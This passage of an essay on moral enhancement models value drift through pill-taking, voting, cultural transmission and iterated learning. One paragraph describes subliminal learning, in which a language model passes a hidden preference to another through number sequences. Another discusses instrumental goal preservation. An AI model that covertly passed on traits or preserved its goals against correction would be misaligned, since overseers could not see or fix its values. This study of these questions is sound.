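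### Steve refuses to go back

In another version of the story, Steve manages to commit himself to not taking pill after pill. He becomes moderately less aggressive, but he also becomes less outraged by injustice. World poverty revolts him less, and he does less about it. The original Steve would have been appalled and wanted to undo the change, but the new Steve doesn't want to, because moral outrage now seems to him too much like violence.

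Fabiano calls such a change irreversible, meaning that Steve is unwilling to undo it, though an antidote may exist and someone else could force him to take it. Steve may also want no further change. Suppose that a pill meant to raise his weight on peace from 0.50 to 0.60 raises it to 0.70 by mistake. That is 0.10 too high by his original standards, but he now considers 0.70 exactly right and is content to stay there.

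Self-reinforcing changes are normally irreversible too, because someone who keeps wanting to go further won't want to go back. But a change can be irreversible without being self-reinforcing. Irreversibility does harm only by keeping an earlier mistake in place, whereas self-reinforcement can lead to disaster even if every pill works as intended. A strict limit of one pill would have kept Steve from favouring extinction, but it wouldn't have restored his concern about poverty.

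Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rational agents have to keep their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because the abandoned goal is no longer its own. In the online discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, she knowingly stops the wall from becoming blue while she still wants it to be blue. The critic seems right, as long as Marian wants a blue wall and not just success at whatever she wants tomorrow.

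Fabiano's argument does not depend on which side of this dispute is right. The clarification *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal* accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The changed Steve therefore has a motive to refuse the antidote, whether or not refusing is rationally required.

### Changing other people

When Steve changes himself, he also changes the person who will decide about the next pill. If he changed someone else, his own values would stay the same. Suppose the village council gives peace a weight of 0.50 and wants the young crews, who keep fighting with the next village, to give it 0.60. The council gives them a drug that works. The crews may now want to be at 0.68, but the council still wants them at 0.60, so it stops. If the drug had overshot, the council could have ordered an antidote whether or not the crews wanted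 one. Someone whose own values haven't changed can therefore prevent both of Steve's problems, but may have to override the wishes of the people they changed. The loop continues only if those people influence later decisions.

One way is for the crews to become modifiers themselves, as when they sit on the council twenty years later. If they want for others what they want for themselves, they will try to bring the next crews to 0.68, and those crews will later want 0.744 for their successors. The numbers are the same as before, but nobody takes more than one course of the drug, so a rule against second courses wouldn't stop the drift.

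People who have been changed can also vote for further changes. Suppose 100 villagers will vote on a stronger drug, with 45 in favour and 55 against. The council first gives a weaker drug to 20 of them, 11 of whom oppose the stronger one. If 6 of those 11 change their minds, the stronger drug wins by 51 votes to 49. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, similarly argues that one legislative decision can lead to another by winning over only a minority of voters, if that minority holds the swing vote. He therefore thinks people should ask whether others are likely to draw a line between the two decisions, not just whether they could.

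Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely in a simplified world where voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics, and like policies less the further they are from a single favourite. There, a policy that is unpopular today stays unpopular, whatever else the voters enact. But this assumes that enacting one policy doesn't change voters' basic preferences, which is what a moral modification tries to do. Even fully rational villagers could therefore move from the weak drug to the strong one, unless they foresaw this and refused the weak one.

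Finally, people with no vote or office can affect what others regard as normal. If nearly all the young men in the harbour are calm, a fisherman who shouts at his crew may start to look dangerous, although nobody minded him before. Neighbours who have never taken the drug may press him to take it, and parents may ask for it so that their sons don't stand out. Volokh describes a legal parallel, in which a law requiring gun owners to register leads people to see gun ownership as a privilege instead of a right, though he doubts that registration would have this effect. Similar doubts apply in the harbour, because calm neighbours might also convince people that the village has solved its problem and needs no more drugs.

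All three influences could operate at once if most of a population took the same drug. Fabiano imagines a drug that makes people more utilitarian. Its users want stronger versions, and after many rounds their values might disgust the people who began the process.

### How closely ideals follow dispositions

Fabiano argues for both effects on conceptual grounds and reports no experiment that tested either. The citalopram experiments didn't test them either, because they measured how people chose and behaved, not how much they wanted to change further. Researchers have simulated agents that choose their own social value orientation, but a simulation can't show how a real person would feel after taking the first pill.

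A good deal depends on how far a person's ideal moves when his disposition moves. In the numerical example, the first pill raised the weight on peace by 0.10, and the weight the person wanted rose by 0.08, from 0.60 to 0.68. Let k be the ratio between the two, which is 0.8 here. If k stays the same and the first pill adds 0.10, then the total change after many pills is

0.10 / (1 − k)

With a k of 0.8, the changes total 0.50, which takes him from 0.50 all the way to 1. With a k of 0.5, he stops at 0.70, which by his original standards is as bad as staying at 0.50. If k is zero, he stops at 0.60, where he wanted to be. So self-reinforcing change could still end somewhere moderate. When Fabiano writes that it eventually leads to extremism, he is in effect assuming that k is large, but he doesn't estimate it. Researchers could try to estimate k by asking volunteers how cooperative they would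 ideally like to be, both on a drug that increases cooperation and on a placebo, without telling them which they had taken.

Fabiano would expect a large k because he thinks moral traits are higher-order desires. If being peaceful consists of wanting to want peace, a drug that makes people more peaceful strengthens that desire. His view of traits is doubtful, but even if it is right, a large k doesn't follow, because wanting to want something is different from wanting to want it *more*. A man who wants to love his wife, and does, may be satisfied with how much he loves her.

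The argument in Fabiano's thesis relies less on higher-order desires. He claims that increasing someone's motivation to perform utilitarian actions also increases her motivation to become able to perform more of them. This may be true of someone who cares about results and thinks stronger motives would help her achieve them. But it isn't true of motivation in general, since hungry people are strongly motivated to eat and rarely want to be hungrier.

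### What might stop Steve

Steve might have another desire that the pills don't change. Fabiano considers whether a third-order desire, a desire about one's second-order desires, could limit further enhancement. He doubts that such desires play any role, because he finds it hard to conceive of wanting to want to want something. But such desires can be ordinary. A man who is attracted to other men may wish, because of his upbringing, that he weren't, and may also wish that he could stop wishing this. Other attitudes could also restrain Steve. He may want to be able to defend his daughter, or he may dread becoming a fanatic, and a drug against aggression might leave both attitudes intact.

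Competing values would probably slow Steve down as well. He begins by thinking that life on Earth is worthwhile, and each further pill puts more of what he values at risk. But if peace gains weight at the expense of everything else, those other values weaken with each pill. In the numerical example, their combined weight falls from 0.50 to 0.256 after three pills. They might therefore keep him from starting, but they would be much less likely to stop him later.

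Steve might also get what he first wanted, since a pill or two might rid him of his violent urges completely. Fabiano keeps the story going by having the pills also change how bad Steve thinks violence is compared with everything else. A man can be completely gentle, with no wish to be gentler, and still think the world is worth having despite its wars. Some drugs might change both his temper and his judgement, but the story gives no reason to think that reducing aggression must change how he judges violence.

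Foresight is a more general safeguard, since the original Steve would refuse the first pill if he knew where it would lead. It is less secure if he doesn't always act on what he knows. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, compare artificial agents with different flaws. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly mistaken beliefs or goals do not get worse over time through self-modification. Agents that sometimes choose slightly less than the best option can get exponentially worse. After t steps, the most that such an agent could lose is

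min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the largest mistake the agent makes, measured by its values at the time of choosing. The discount factor γ is how much the agent cares about a benefit one step later compared with the same benefit now, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most value it could ever lose. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to about 1 at the 45th, and reaches the maximum of 10 by the 67th. Discounting makes distant losses look small, so a loss that seems tiny when the agent chooses a modification may be a thousand times larger when it arrives. Similarly, villagers who care mainly about the next few years might accept a drug that would have terrible effects on their values fifty years later.

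These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every agent of this kind would do so badly. Their model also leaves out anyone who could correct the agent, whereas Steve may have friends and a doctor. But the agents in the model control their modifications perfectly, while Steve's pills may not work as intended. Foresight would still protect him from the more obvious disasters. It would protect the village less well, because a council member who sees where the drugs are leading can vote against the next one but can't decide for his successors.

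## How changes add up when each generation shapes the next

Parents who want children just like themselves never quite succeed, and a village that shaped its children with drugs would make mistakes too. How far values drift over many generations depends heavily on whether people undo these mistakes, pass them on unchanged or make them larger. A few simple models show how large the difference can be. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models for moral dispositions, so the figures for the fishing village are only illustrations.

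### Errors that nobody corrects

Let v be the village's average cooperativeness, with 0 as the founders' average. One unit of v is the standard deviation among the founders, a measure of how much they differed from one another. On a bell curve, a founder at 1 was more cooperative than about 84% of the others. Each generation tries to raise children exactly as cooperative as itself, but misses by a random error ε with a standard deviation of 0.1:

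vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + εₙ

This is a random walk, because errors are equally likely in both directions and nothing brings the village back to where it started. After n generations, the standard deviation of v is 0.1 × √n, which is 0.5 after 25 generations and 1.0 after 100, or about 2,500 years. By then, roughly a third of such villages would have an average above 1 or below −1. The founders would have thought a typical villager in those villages unusually cooperative or unusually selfish, even though every generation wanted children like itself.

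How far the village drifts depends on whether its families all make the same mistake. Suppose there are 100 families, and each misses by about 0.1 independently of the others. Most of these errors cancel, so the village average misses by only about 0.01 per generation, and the standard deviation of its total drift after 100 generations is 0.1. If every family instead uses the same drug, and each generation's drug has its own small fault, all the families miss in the same direction and their errors don't cancel. A drug as accurate as the average parent would therefore make the village drift ten times as far.

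### Anchors and amplification

An anchor is anything that pulls dispositions back towards a fixed point. Perhaps children find it hard to learn a level of cooperativeness far from the founders' level, so that each generation loses a fraction k of the deviation it would otherwise have inherited:

vₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)vₙ + εₙ

The spread of possible outcomes now grows only until the pull removes as much variation as new errors add. With a k of 0.1, this happens at a standard deviation of

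0.1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.23

The spread will still be about 0.23 after a million generations. Even a very weak anchor eventually stops the spread from growing. With k = 0.01, the spread settles at about 0.71.

Amplification works in the opposite direction. If people who have become more peaceful want their children to be more peaceful still, each generation may enlarge the deviation it inherited. With 5% amplification and no new errors, the rule is

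vₙ₊₁ = 1.05vₙ

An initial deviation of 0.1 doubles about every 14 generations and reaches roughly 1.15 after 50. The table shows what happens when, starting from the founders' average, every generation also adds a random error of 0.1.

| Rule | Spread after 50 generations | Spread after 100 generations | Variance at generation 50 due to the first ten errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 0.71 | 1.0 | 20% |
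| Pull of 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.02% |
| Amplification of 5% | 3.6 | 41 | 63% |

When values drift as a random walk, an error made by the first generation matters exactly as much as one made by the fiftieth. Early errors barely matter if an anchor pulls each generation's values back toward a fixed point, but they matter most if each generation amplifies the errors it inherits.

Nobody could be 41 standard deviations more cooperative than the founders, so amplification would have to weaken as people approached some limit, and the model is useful only for the early stages. An anchor may also be at work. If amplification adds 5% and the anchor removes 10%, each generation keeps about 95% of the deviation it inherited, and the spread settles at 0.32. If the percentages were reversed, the spread would keep growing. A self-reinforcing desire therefore makes the spread keep growing only if it is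 stronger than whatever holds people back.

### When early chance decides

Chance can also decide how common a disposition becomes. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, describes an urn that George Pólya used to model the spread of disease. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red balls always settles to a fixed value, but every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

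Suppose a trusting person and a wary person found a village, and each newcomer adopts the disposition of a randomly chosen resident. If the first newcomer copies the trusting founder, the chance that most residents will be trusting in the long run rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the next two newcomers also become trusting, it rises to 15/16. Once the village has a thousand residents, one more trusting newcomer changes the share of trusting residents by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Page calls this kind of process phat-dependent, because the odds for the next newcomer depend on how many residents have each disposition but not on the order in which they arrived.

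In *History Matters*, Hand uses the urn to model cases in which historical accident determines the final outcome. His examples include the QWERTY keyboard layout and the petrol engine's success over steam, although Page doubts that petrol succeeded by accident.

Small changes to the urn's rules make a large difference. In one variant, whoever draws a ball also adds some balls of the other colour. Pemantle notes that the share of each colour then always tends to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. A little random disagreement with one's elders might likewise pull a village back towards an even split, but the pull can be extremely slow. With 1,000 balls and one, the expected distance from one half shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−0.002) after n draws, so halving it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. If each draw added nine balls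 of the colour drawn and one of the other, halving it would take only 32 times as many.

Early chance can have a more extreme effect if newcomers follow the majority more than in proportion to its size. Suppose the chance of copying a disposition is proportional to the square of the number of people who have it. With two trusting residents and one wary one, the next newcomer has a 4/5 chance of becoming trusting, compared with 2/3 in Pólya's urn. According to a result in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014), every newcomer from some point on will then have the same disposition, and which one may depend on the first few arrivals.

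### Parents who want children like themselves

Newcomers to the urn copy whomever they happen to meet, but parents usually try to influence what their children become. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model parents with "imperfect empathy", who care about their children but judge the children's choices by their own preferences. A cautious mother whose daughter sails in storms will think the daughter is making a bad choice, however much the daughter enjoys it. In the model, parents therefore always prefer a child with their own trait.

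Each parent has one child, and there are two traits, a and b. Let q be the share of people with trait a. A parent with trait a succeeds in passing it on directly with probability d_a. Otherwise the child copies a randomly chosen member of the population, who has trait a with probability q. The child of such a parent therefore ends up with trait a with probability

d_a + (1 − d_a)q

Parents with trait b have a success rate of d_b. Their child ends up with trait a only if they fail and the child then copies someone who has it, which happens with probability (1 − d_b)q. Weighting the two kinds of family by their numbers gives the share in the next generation:

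q′ = q[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] + (1 − q)(1 − d_b)q

This simplifies to

q′ = q + q(1 − q)(d_a − d_b)

Bisin and Verdier use the equivalent formula for continuous time. For one step of the discrete version, suppose 200 of 1,000 families are trusting (trait a) and 800 are wary (trait b), with success rates of 0.6 and 0.3. The trusting parents succeed with 120 children, and 16 of their other 80 become trusting by copying someone else. The wary parents fail with 560 children, of whom 112 become trusting. The next generation has 248 trusting members, which matches the formula's result of 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.248.

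If trusting parents always had the higher success rate, wariness would eventually disappear. But the rates depend on how hard parents try, and parents have less reason to try when their trait is common. If nearly everyone in the village is trusting, trusting parents can rely on the neighbours to make their child trusting too.

To see what follows, suppose that achieving a success rate of d costs a parent d²/2, and that the parent gains G from having a child with her own trait. A trusting parent then chooses d_a to maximise

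G_a[d_a + (1 − d_a)q] − d_a²/2

The best choice is d_a = (1 − q)G_a. By the same reasoning, wary parents choose d_b = qG_b. The share stops changing when the two rates are equal, which happens at

q* = G_a / (G_a + G_b)

If G_a is 0.6 and G_b is 0.4, trusting people eventually make up 60% of the village. When their share is below 60%, trusting parents try harder than wary parents and the share rises. When it is above 60%, it falls. The table shows the share of trusting people over time from two very different starting shares.

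| Generation | Starting at 20% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% |
| 1 | 26% | 87% |
| 5 | 48% | 75% |
| 10 | 57% | 65% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% |

Bisin and Verdier prove a more general version. If each group's success rate falls steadily as its trait spreads, and reaches zero when everyone has the trait, the population approaches the same mixture from any start in which both traits exist. So neither a founding accident nor a later mistake has a lasting effect. The group that minds more about having a child with the other trait ends up with the larger share, whether or not its own trait is better.

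The effort is also wasteful. At the 60% mixture, both kinds of parent succeed directly with 24% of their children, and their efforts cancel out. Bisin and Verdier show that a policy could produce the same shares with less effort by having only one group try to influence its children, or neither group once the mixture is stable. Parents who spent money on rival drugs for trust and wariness could be wasting it in the same way.

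In another of Bisin and Verdier's examples, parents have the same motives as in the first, but a parent can succeed directly only if the first role model her child meets also has the parent's trait. A small minority then has little reason to try, since its children will mostly meet people of the other kind. With the same gains as before, trusting people disappear if they start below 40% of the population and take over completely if they start above it, so early events decide the outcome.

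### Perfect control

A technology that let all parents choose their children's traits would make both success rates 1. The formula then gives

q′ = q + q(1 − q)(1 − 1) = q

Under perfect control, if one family in five is trusting at the start, one in five will be trusting forever. Such control eliminates copying errors, but it also makes the effects of every earlier accident permanent.

This can happen even if control isn't perfect at first. Suppose a new drug cuts the cost of any given success rate by 90%. Wary parents will then aim for a 100% success rate whenever the trusting share is above 25%, and trusting parents will do so whenever it is below about 83%. Any share between those limits stays where it is, whereas before the drug it would have moved to 60%. Bisin and Verdier exclude this case by assuming that success rates stay below 100%, which is reasonable for ordinary upbringing.

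They also assume that parents want children like themselves. With perfect control, parents who fall short of their own ideals would choose children slightly more peaceful or trusting than they are. Even without errors, amplification could still change the village's values a great deal. So perfect control keeps values fixed only if people are satisfied with the values they have.

### What children find easy to learn

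The children in Bisin and Verdier's model simply acquire a trait, but real children have to infer their elders' values from the behavior they see, and they may find some values easier to learn than others. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies what happens when each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. The paper is about language, but the mathematics applies to anything passed on like this.

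Their learners follow Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine earlier expectations with new evidence. Before seeing any evidence, a learner gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). After seeing data d, she gives it the probability

P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d|h) is the chance of seeing these data if h is true, and P(d) is their overall chance. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, so it needn't be a conscious belief.

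Suppose the fishers follow one of two customs when a boat is in trouble. The generous custom is to rescue anyone, and the narrow custom is to rescue only boats from their own village. Half the boats in trouble are local, and adults break their custom 5% of the time. Each child sees one adult decide whether to help a boat. Children have a slight bias towards the generous custom, giving it a prior probability of 0.6.

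A child who sees a decision about a local boat still gives the generous custom a 60% probability, because people are supposed to rescue local boats under both customs. If she sees someone rescue a foreign boat, that probability rises to about 97%, and if she sees someone abandon one, it falls to about 7%. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners then choose a custom by what they call sampling, which means choosing at random in line with these probabilities. A child at 60% therefore adopts the generous custom 60% of the time.

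The chance that the next generation is generous is 76% if the founders are generous and 36% if they are narrow. After five generations, the chances are 60.4% and 59.4%, so the founders' custom has almost no effect. Both chances keep getting closer to the children's prior of 60%.

Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens under quite general conditions. It happens because the founders influence the chain only once, whereas the prior affects what every generation learns. Once the chance that an adult is generous equals the prior, it stays there. The child then sees each kind of behaviour exactly as often as the prior predicts, so her updated probabilities average out to the prior.

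A village in this example keeps switching between customs forever, rather than settling on the one children find easiest, and is generous about 60% of the time. If there were many villages with the same biases, about 60% would be generous at any moment. So societies can differ widely even if they share an inborn bias, as long as that bias leaves several values fairly easy to learn.

The founders' influence can also last a very long time. Suppose all the boats in trouble are foreign, so that the customs never agree, and adults break their custom only one time in a thousand. The founders' influence then halves about every 166 generations, or roughly 4,000 years. If adults never broke their custom, the founders' choice would last forever. Perfect control has the same effect in the model of parents, but there it comes from drugs, while here it comes from clear and consistent examples.

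The result changes if children always adopt whichever custom seems more probable. A child who sees only a local rescue will then become generous every time, instead of 60% of the time. With the original numbers, about 95% of adults are generous in the long run. The figure is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so a bias too slight to notice in a single child could shape almost the whole society.

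In both versions, all learners have the same prior and each learns from just one person. Children might also learn from the world, for example by noticing whether the people they rescue later rescue them. The long-run result would then depend partly on what works. Griffiths and Kalish also stress that a prior need not be inborn, because it can reflect limited memory or experience in other areas of life. A prior that anchors one custom could therefore be partly a product of culture, and could itself drift.

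### Chains of learners in experiments

*Iterated Learning*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces experiments of this kind back to Frederic Bartlett, who had people reproduce pictures and stories from memory and gave each reproduction to the next person to reproduce. Later researchers ran chains in which people learned miniature languages, or songbirds learned songs.

In an experiment published in 2007, the two researchers who had worked out the Bayesian proof and a colleague tested the prediction on 288 psychology students. They chose a task for which earlier research had shown people's bias. Each student saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of a matching vertical bar. After each of 50 training guesses, a computer showed the correct height. The student then made 50 more guesses without correction, and these became the "correct" answers for the next student.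 The students didn't know that their guesses would train someone else.

The students formed 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned one of four rules, with eight chains for each rule. Under these rules, height rose with width, fell with width, followed a U-shaped curve or had no systematic relation to width. People generally find the rising rule easiest.

Within a few generations, 28 of the 32 chains had converged on the rising rule, including most of those that had started with the falling rule or with random pairs. Three chains ended on the falling rule (two had started with it and one with random pairs), and one had not settled. The theory allows for such exceptions if people can learn the falling rule but find it harder. Nine generations are too few to show whether those chains would eventually have changed.

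This is good evidence that people's biases can overwhelm what the first learner knew, but weaker evidence about moral dispositions. The students had no reason to care which rule they passed on, whereas parents may work hard to keep an unpopular custom alive. The students also didn't have to live by the rule, so the experiment couldn't show whether people want to keep dispositions that are easy to learn.

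Traits can also pass between language models without appearing in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model to love a certain animal and had it write only number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences sometimes picked up the preference (described in Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*).

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, the share of a model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share was only 12.9% when the researchers left out a standard instruction that the model had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains a small addition to them. They could not examine the effect in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training procedure.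 These experiments also involved only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show whether a hidden preference would grow or fade along a chain.

### When people can move the anchor

None of these researchers considers what would happen if each generation could alter the learners themselves, but their models make the following inference plausible. Ordinary upbringing changes what children see and hear but leaves their inborn biases roughly as they were, so those biases can pull each new generation back towards values that people find easy to learn. Direct modification could change the biases, and therefore which values later generations are pulled towards.

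In the rescue example, suppose the village alters its children so that their prior for the generous custom is 0.9 instead of 0.6. The village will then be generous about 90% of the time in the long run, even if nobody changes how they teach. If the alteration goes wrong and produces a prior of 0.2, the founders' descendants will eventually be narrow most of the time, even if the founders set a perfect example.

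The anchor might also begin to follow the villagers' current values. Suppose parents alter their children's biases to match their own dispositions more closely, closing a fraction m of the gap in each generation. If a is the anchor's position, then

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ − k(vₙ − aₙ) + εₙ

aₙ₊₁ = aₙ + m(vₙ − aₙ)

If both k and m are 0.1, the villagers' dispositions and the anchor move towards each other at the same speed and eventually meet halfway, so half of every error becomes permanent. The spread is about 0.53 after 100 generations, 1.0 after 400 and 5 after 10,000, whereas with a fixed anchor it would have stayed at 0.23. The villagers' dispositions are again following a random walk, half as fast as the original one. This happens even if no generation wants anything extreme and each only makes it a little easier for its children to share its values.

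Not every modification would move the anchor. If Ines takes a drug as an adult, her daughter is still born with the usual biases. The daughter may learn from a gentler mother, but whatever pulled earlier generations back will pull her back too. A drug that the village gives to every infant would move the anchor only while the village kept giving it. Inherited genetic changes are the greater risk because they would last without being renewed.

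Nobody knows how strongly inborn biases influence moral dispositions, so it is uncertain how much they currently protect against value drift. The wide variation in customs suggests that their influence is weak in some areas. Evolution also changes the biases themselves, though usually over far longer periods than a few generations. Nor is their influence necessarily good. If children learn loyalty to their own group more easily than fairness to strangers, a society that has become fair may keep slipping back, and its members would have a respectable reason to change the biases.

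## What happens in a society where dispositions can be chosen and copied

Moral dispositions could also spread between adults within a single generation. If Ines's neighbour seems happier after taking a drug, Ines may take it too. *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (Sandberg and Fabiano, 2017) simulates such a society. Its agents reliably became cooperative only when the simulation kept removing the poorest.

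### How the simulation works

Each of the 100 agents has a social value orientation. These are some of the pure types:

| Orientation | Own benefit | Other player's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | wants more | wants more |
| Individualist | wants more | doesn't care |
| Altruist | doesn't care | wants more |
| Competitor | wants more | wants less |
| Martyr | wants less | wants more |
| Sadomasochist | wants less | wants less |

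An agent can be a blend of types. Let w list how strongly it leans towards each type, α the weight that each type puts on its own benefit, and β the weight that each type puts on the other player's benefit. If the agent gains S and the other player gains O, its satisfaction is

S(w·α) + O(w·β)

Suppose Ines gains 4 and her neighbour loses 1. Her satisfaction is 4 if she is a pure individualist, −1 if she is a pure altruist, and 1.5 if she is prosocial and gives each outcome a weight of 0.5. Sandberg and Fabiano separately record an agent's total material benefit, which they call vitality. Ines's vitality goes up by 4 whatever her orientation.

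A standard run lasts 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent plays ten two-person games with random partners, usually for random payoffs. The agents know one another's orientations and play equilibrium strategies, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. After the round, an agent compares itself with others and moves its orientation towards that of a more successful agent:

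w_new = (1 − r)w_old + r·w_other

The imitation rate r is the fraction of the distance that a weight moves toward the imitated person's weight, so if r is 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way. Each weight also has a 1% chance of changing at random, because people sometimes make larger changes by accident or on purpose.

Some runs add a poverty threshold, usually set at the bottom 5% of vitality scores. Agents below it disappear, and either typical humans or copies of randomly chosen agents take their places. Most of the typical humans are somewhere between individualist and prosocial, though a few are competitors.

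### Two stable states

When the simulation removed no agents, populations that started with random orientations moved towards one of two attractors (states that a system approaches from many starting points). Agents were broadly prosocial in one and broadly sadomasochistic in the other, where they were satisfied when everyone did badly.

Both states are stable because everyone in them wants the same thing. Two prosocial players are both pleased with an outcome in which each gains 3, and two sadomasochists are just as pleased with one in which each loses 3. Two competitors can never both be satisfied, because their scores always add up to zero. If each puts a weight of 0.5 on their own payoff and −0.5 on the other's, an outcome that gives one 5 and the other 1 scores 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Two martyrs' scores also add up to zero. Agents who copy satisfied neighbours therefore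 tend to abandon the competitive and martyr orientations.

The sadomasochistic state is partly an artefact of the model. In random games, losses are as easy to pursue as gains, but real people feel physical pain, and few would buy a drug that made them want to suffer. Sandberg and Fabiano suggest that evolution and culture have strongly selected against such orientations. Still, the reason the state is stable also applies to more ordinary values. In this model, an orientation lasts if its holders can all be satisfied together, whether or not it is good.

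Removing the poorest 5% almost always made the sadomasochistic state unstable, and higher thresholds made the prosocial state even more robust. Thresholds of about 1% produced the most variation. Populations then became fluctuating mixtures of prosocial and sadomasochistic agents, even if they had started with typical human orientations. Sandberg and Fabiano doubt that such societies would be viable.

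The removals seem to explain most of the result. A steady supply of typical humans as replacements would also pull any population back towards normal, but the results were very similar when copies of random agents filled the gaps instead, except that orientations became more varied.

The article's abstract describes the prosocial state as broadly stable, provided that very low payoffs lead to removal. In the discussion section, however, Sandberg and Fabiano say they think the realistic threshold is below 5%, and quite possibly below 1%, because poverty kills relatively few people in developed countries. If so, no single state would be stable once people could freely change their orientations. It is hard to know how seriously to take either figure because a round has no definite length, so losing 1% of the population per round could mean losing it every week or every decade.

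The range of available drugs also mattered. If agents could change only how individualistic or prosocial they were, the prosocial state was fairly robust even at very low thresholds. But nobody knows which drugs companies would develop first, or how they would market them. Sandberg and Fabiano cite research in which people were less willing to enhance traits they saw as fundamental, such as kindness and empathy, so demand might be low.

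Most other settings made little difference, including the agents' starting orientations and how rationally they played. In some runs, agents were more likely to copy certain celebrities, but celebrities with unusual values moved the population towards those values only temporarily.

It also made no visible difference whether agents judged others' success by how satisfied those others were or by the agents' own standards. This is surprising because judging by one's present values is supposed to protect against some kinds of drift. Sandberg and Fabiano suggest that agents mostly compared themselves with others who had similar orientations, so the two standards usually gave the same result. If so, a person's own standards offer little protection when her neighbours' values drift along with hers.

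### How copying satisfied people can make everyone less satisfied

Suppose two fishers face a prisoner's dilemma when deciding whether to keep to the catch limit. Each gains 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gains 4 and the other loses 1.

In a village of prosocial people, everyone keeps to the limit and has a satisfaction of 3. Now an individualist moves in and cheats everybody. His satisfaction is 4, so other villagers start to copy him. As individualists become more common they increasingly cheat each other, and gain less. If p is the share of people who are still prosocial, the average scores are

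individualist: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

prosocial: 3p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 1.5p

A prosocial person who is cheated scores 1.5, because she is partly pleased for the cheat. Copying stops when a third of the village is still prosocial, because everyone's satisfaction is then 2. Each person who switched was copying someone more satisfied than herself, yet the whole village is less satisfied than when it began.

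These numbers are invented, but Sandberg and Fabiano report the same general result, that everybody's satisfaction can fall when individuals maximise their own. Economists already knew that self-interest can leave everyone poorer, and letting people choose what satisfies them doesn't remove the problem.

In the example, Ines could have protected herself by judging the options by her own prosocial values. Under those values, cheating an honest neighbour is worth only 1.5, compared with 3 for cooperating, so she would have had no reason to copy the newcomer.

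The example also gives a reason to doubt that removing the poor always favours cooperation. When copying stops, the individualists gain 2 units per game on average, while the prosocial villagers gain only a third of a unit, so a poverty threshold would remove the prosocial villagers first.

When Sandberg and Fabiano had their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, populations moved back and forth between mostly cooperating and mostly cheating. Prosocial agents could invade an uncooperative population, and individualists could exploit a cooperative one. Behaviour changed quickly once the number of credible cooperators crossed a threshold, but orientations had often been shifting slowly beforehand. A village that watched only how people behaved could therefore miss most of the drift. Average satisfaction sometimes fell as a population became more cooperative, because agents adapted to an uncooperative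 society were unhappy in the new one even though they were gaining more.

### An agent that looks ahead

Sandberg and Fabiano also consider a single agent that thinks about which orientation to have, instead of copying. Let U(a, o) be its satisfaction, by its present values, when it does a and the others do o. With its present values it will choose a*, the action that maximises U. If it changed its values to U′, it would choose a different action, a*′. According to the article, the agent should make the change if

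U(a*′, o) − U(a*, o) > 0

Taken literally, this condition can never hold. Since a* is already the best action by the agent's present values, no other action can beat it if everyone else does the same thing in both cases. The agent can gain only if others respond to the change. A better condition is

U(a*′, o′) − U(a*, o) > 0

where o′ is what the others do after the agent changes. Sandberg and Fabiano seem to have this in mind, because they attribute the gain to better joint actions.

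In the catch limit example, suppose each of Ines's neighbours puts a weight of 0.7 on his own benefit and 0.3 on hers. With the payoffs above, he will keep to the limit if he expects her to, and cheat if he expects her to cheat. While Ines is a pure individualist, everyone expects her to cheat, so both sides cheat and she gains 1. If she takes a drug that gives her the same weights as her neighbours, and they know it, they can trust each other to keep to the limit and she gains 3. She is better off even by her old, selfish standards. If she took the drug secretly, her neighbours would go on cheating and she would gain nothing from it.

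In random games against agents with random orientations, Sandberg and Fabiano find that it is rational for an individualist to become an altruist and vice versa, so the agent would keep switching between the two. A prosocial agent can't do better by changing, so it stays as it is. Sandberg and Fabiano think this might help explain why most people are fairly prosocial.

This result is more reassuring than the story of Steve, in which each pill he took made him want another. But the model doesn't include desires about desires, so a prosocial agent in it wants only good outcomes for itself and others, and has no desire to become more prosocial. We therefore can't tell from this result whether real people would reinforce their own changes as Steve does.

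Sandberg and Fabiano also assume that nobody else is changing at the same time. If the whole village were choosing new orientations, each person would have to predict what the others would choose, and they might all guess wrong.

### Why strong copying makes a society brittle

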